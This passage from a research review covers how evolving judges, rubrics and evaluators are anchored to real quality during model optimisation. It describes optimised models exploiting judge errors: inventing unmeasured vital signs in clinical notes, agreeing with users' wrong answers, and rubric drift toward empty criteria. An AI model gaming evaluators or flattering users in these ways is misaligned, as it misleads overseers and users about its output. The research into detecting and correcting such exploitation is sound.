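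The code reviewer's verdicts probably contributed little to the winning DeepSWE coder. Iacob and colleagues compared the verdicts with the test results and found that every listed reviewer before the last accepted at least 81% of the failing solutions. The last reviewer accepted only 21%, but it also rejected about two-thirds of the working solutions, and it took over when the winning coder already existed. The reviewer may have helped the search in another way, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts it shared with the coder.

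The early reviewers' anchor scores rose with the first replacements, but these reviewers could hardly tell good solutions from bad ones among those the search produced. Scores on a labelled set can therefore improve even when the set lacks the cases that matter most during the search.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, examine which outputs experts should label when a developer can afford only a few labels. The developer uses the labels to correct the judge, and then optimises a model against the corrected judge. Their analysis assumes that optimisation makes the probability of an output x proportional to

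(original probability of x) × exp(β × score of x),

where β is the optimisation pressure. If the judge overrates an output by 2 points and β is 4, the output becomes exp(8), or about 3,000, times more common relative to correctly scored ones.

Developers often label a random sample of the original model's outputs, but such a sample easily misses rare errors. In the study's clinical notes experiment, 1.6% of the original model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs, such as a pulse nobody had measured. A random sample of eight notes has a 12% chance of including such a note.

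Sampling from the model after optimisation finds the judge's largest error but can hide the others. Suppose four kinds of bad output are equally common at first, and the judge scores them 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. With β = 1, the optimised model produces the first kind about 20 times as often as the second and 150 times as often as the third. Labels on these samples correct the judge's score for the first kind, and the next round of optimisation then favours the second.

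*Envelope sampling* chooses which outputs to label before the judge is corrected. It is designed to account for every judge within a chosen distance of the current one, since the corrected judge could be any of these. For each output, it takes the highest probability that a model optimised against any of these judges would give it. It then rescales these values to sum to 1 and uses them as the probabilities for drawing the outputs to label.

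The justification is a bound on the loss compared with optimising for true quality directly:

loss ≤ (β/2) × coverage factor × variance of the remaining error.

The loss includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The variance measures how far the corrected judge still is from the truth on the sampled outputs. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under one of the optimised models and its probability in the labelling sample. If an optimised model could produce an output half the time, but that output makes up only 1% of the sample, the factor is at least 50.

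No sampling method has a lower worst-case coverage factor than envelope sampling. Let m(x) be the highest probability that any of the optimised models gives to output x. A factor of C requires C × (sampling probability of x) ≥ m(x) for every output. Summing over all outputs gives C ≥ the sum of m(x), because the sampling probabilities sum to 1. Envelope sampling reaches this minimum.

In practice, the developer can sample outputs from the model optimised against the current judge, giving rarer outputs a higher chance of being kept. The theory assumes that true quality lies within the chosen distance of the judge, but there is usually no way to verify this.

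Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the clinical task, a small model wrote notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored the notes for completeness. Another model rewrote the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. In the other task, the user suggested wrong answers to factual questions, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user.

| Outputs labelled | Notes with three or more invented vital signs, 64 updates | The same, 128 updates | Wrong answers after 256 labels |
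|---|---|---|---|
| From the original model | 29 of 192 | 19.8% | 33.5% |
| From the optimised model | 1 of 192 | not reported | 4.8% |
| Envelope sampling | 4 of 192 | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The question-answering model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% of the time after being optimised against the uncorrected judge. Labelling answers drawn from the original model did almost nothing to correct the judge, because 97% of those answers were correct. Collecting a label for every possible answer would take about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 from the original model. These figures come from exact calculations over two possible answers per question, not from training.

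One pair of rewritten clinical rubrics shows how the choice of notes can affect scoring. The rubric based on the original model's notes gave zero for vital signs if the conversation contained none, so inventing some could not lower a note's score on that item. The rubric based on envelope samples did not count missing information as a defect if the conversation never provided it, and gave zero for invented numbers.

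The clinical results are less decisive about envelope sampling. Labelling the optimised model's outputs worked at least as well, with fewer unsupported claims per note (3.56 compared with 4.62). The two methods' choices overlapped on 17 of 24 notes. But in a simulation with the four unequal errors above, labelling the optimised model's outputs left a loss above 3.4, while envelope sampling reduced it to below 0.2 with 64 labels. The reference labels for the clinical notes came from GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, so the experiment shows that a judge can move closer to a stronger model.

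For an evolutionary search, this means running a short pilot against the current judge and having experts label the winners. Having them also label some high-scoring candidates of rarer kinds would guard against missing the judge's other errors when one exploit dominates the winners.

### Rubrics rewritten during training

Some methods add or rewrite criteria at every training step. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a human-written rubric for each question. In one example, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. An answer that adds an irrelevant chemical detail gets the same score as one that stays on the subject.

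At each step, the method pairs answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. A language model lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. Eight comparisons yield about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed. If a new behavior such as self-praise appears, the comparison can expose it while it is still spreading.

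The human-written criteria always stay in the rubric, which limits drift. Rezaei and colleagues also tested the trained models on public benchmarks and on separate questions graded only with human-written rubrics. They report improvements of up to 8% over training with fixed rubrics. Their theory shows that missing criteria can distort training only in proportion to their total weight. It does not cover new criteria that are wrong, and a language model alone decides which differences deserve points.

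EvoRubrics trains the rubric writer too. One base model has two sets of added weights, one for answering questions and one for writing rubrics. The system scores several answers with several rubrics at each step. A rubric earns a reward for four things:

- its scores for the answers differ widely;
- its criteria differ from one another in meaning;
- it resembles a rubric prepared in advance;
- answers revised with its help score higher on the prepared rubric.

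The last two rewards tie the new rubric to the prepared one. Ding and colleagues report that the method beat both fixed and other changing rubrics on medical and general benchmarks. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the benchmark scores may share some of the training scores' errors.

### Robot programs and capture the flag

In robotics and games, a simulator or a match result can show whether the evaluator led the search in the right direction. *MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) searched for programs that control robots in long tasks. One task was to move a tower of four cubes between containers without placing a larger cube on a smaller one. Success or failure alone gives the search little guidance here, because almost every early program fails.

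MEMENTO evolves its evaluator before it searches for robot programs. A language model writes eight evaluator programs, which score the same ten recorded runs of an initial robot program. A majority vote of ten further model judgements selects one evaluator, and the next eight are variations on it. After five rounds, the system freezes the winner and begins the search. Candidates from that search can't influence the evaluator, so it can't drift along with them.

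The search did not use the success rate, so it could serve as an independent check. The final programs succeeded in 97% of runs on the tower task and 100% on a household task. With evaluators that had not gone through this selection, no program succeeded. The evaluator's scores also correlated strongly with actual success (0.92 and 0.87), and the best tower program worked in 9 of 10 trials on a physical robot. Each setting had only three searches, but the difference in success rates is large. It suggests that revising an evaluator before the search can be enough when the goal is clear but partial progress is hard to measure.

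Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, evolved strategies for a capture-the-flag game between teams of three boats. The evaluator is a pool of opponents. Each new champion joins the pool, and the opponent it finds hardest gets twice the weight. The evaluator becomes stricter, but a strategy still has to win actual games.

The evolved strategies won 61.7% of games against five opponents that were not used in the search. The best rival method won 34.2%, although it had won 78.0% against the opponents it trained on. In an international competition, the strategy came first in the hardware round-robin and third in simulation. Each method had 400 iterations in the comparison, but the new method used more computing time because it played extra games.

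Those extra games may have mattered more than the changing opponents. Scores from three games per opponent barely correlated with scores from 20 to 40 games (0.11), so the system retested its leading strategies over 20 games. In single test runs, removing this retest lowered the final score from 0.521 to 0.385, while keeping the opponent pool fixed lowered it to 0.450. If a search stalls, the developer should check whether the evaluator is noisy before changing what it rewards.

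### What holds a changing evaluator in place

These methods differ in how often the evaluator changes and in what ties it to real quality:

| Method | When the evaluator changes | What ties it to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Between epochs | Human decisions, human grades or tested programs |
| Envelope sampling | Once, before optimisation | Labels on outputs that optimisation could favour |
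| Online rubric elicitation | At every training step | Human-written criteria that stay in the rubric |
| EvoRubrics | At every training step | Similarity to a prepared rubric, and progress on it |
| MEMENTO | Only before the main search | Model votes, with task success measured separately |
| Capture the flag | When a new champion appears | Results of games |

The tie is strongest when the score depends on an actual outcome, such as the result of a game or a program test. Human labels are the next best, but they protect only against errors that appear in the labelled examples. For example, the paper reviewers had to judge machine-written papers, but their anchor set contained only human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues themselves warn that a weak or biased anchor lets evaluators drift, and that even a good one confines them to the standards it already contains.

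EvoRubrics includes a version with no anchor. It drops the prepared rubric and rewards a new one for spreading out the scores, for having varied criteria, and for producing revisions that score higher on that same new rubric. The criterion "ends with a blessing" would do well on all three rewards without making any answer better. It separates the answers well if half of them have a blessing, it differs from the medical criteria, and the model can easily add a blessing when it revises. Ding and colleagues report meaningful gains for this version. The base model probably starts with mostly sensible criteria, but nothing in the reward would stop it from moving away from them in a longer run.

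The anchor could be readers' blind comparisons of late-round candidates for stories, or past products with known sales for product concepts, though past sales may be a poor guide to a new kind of product. If neither is available, keeping the evaluator fixed and the search short is safer. A fixed evaluator's errors at least stay the same, so someone who later obtains trusted labels can still find those errors and rescore the stored candidates.
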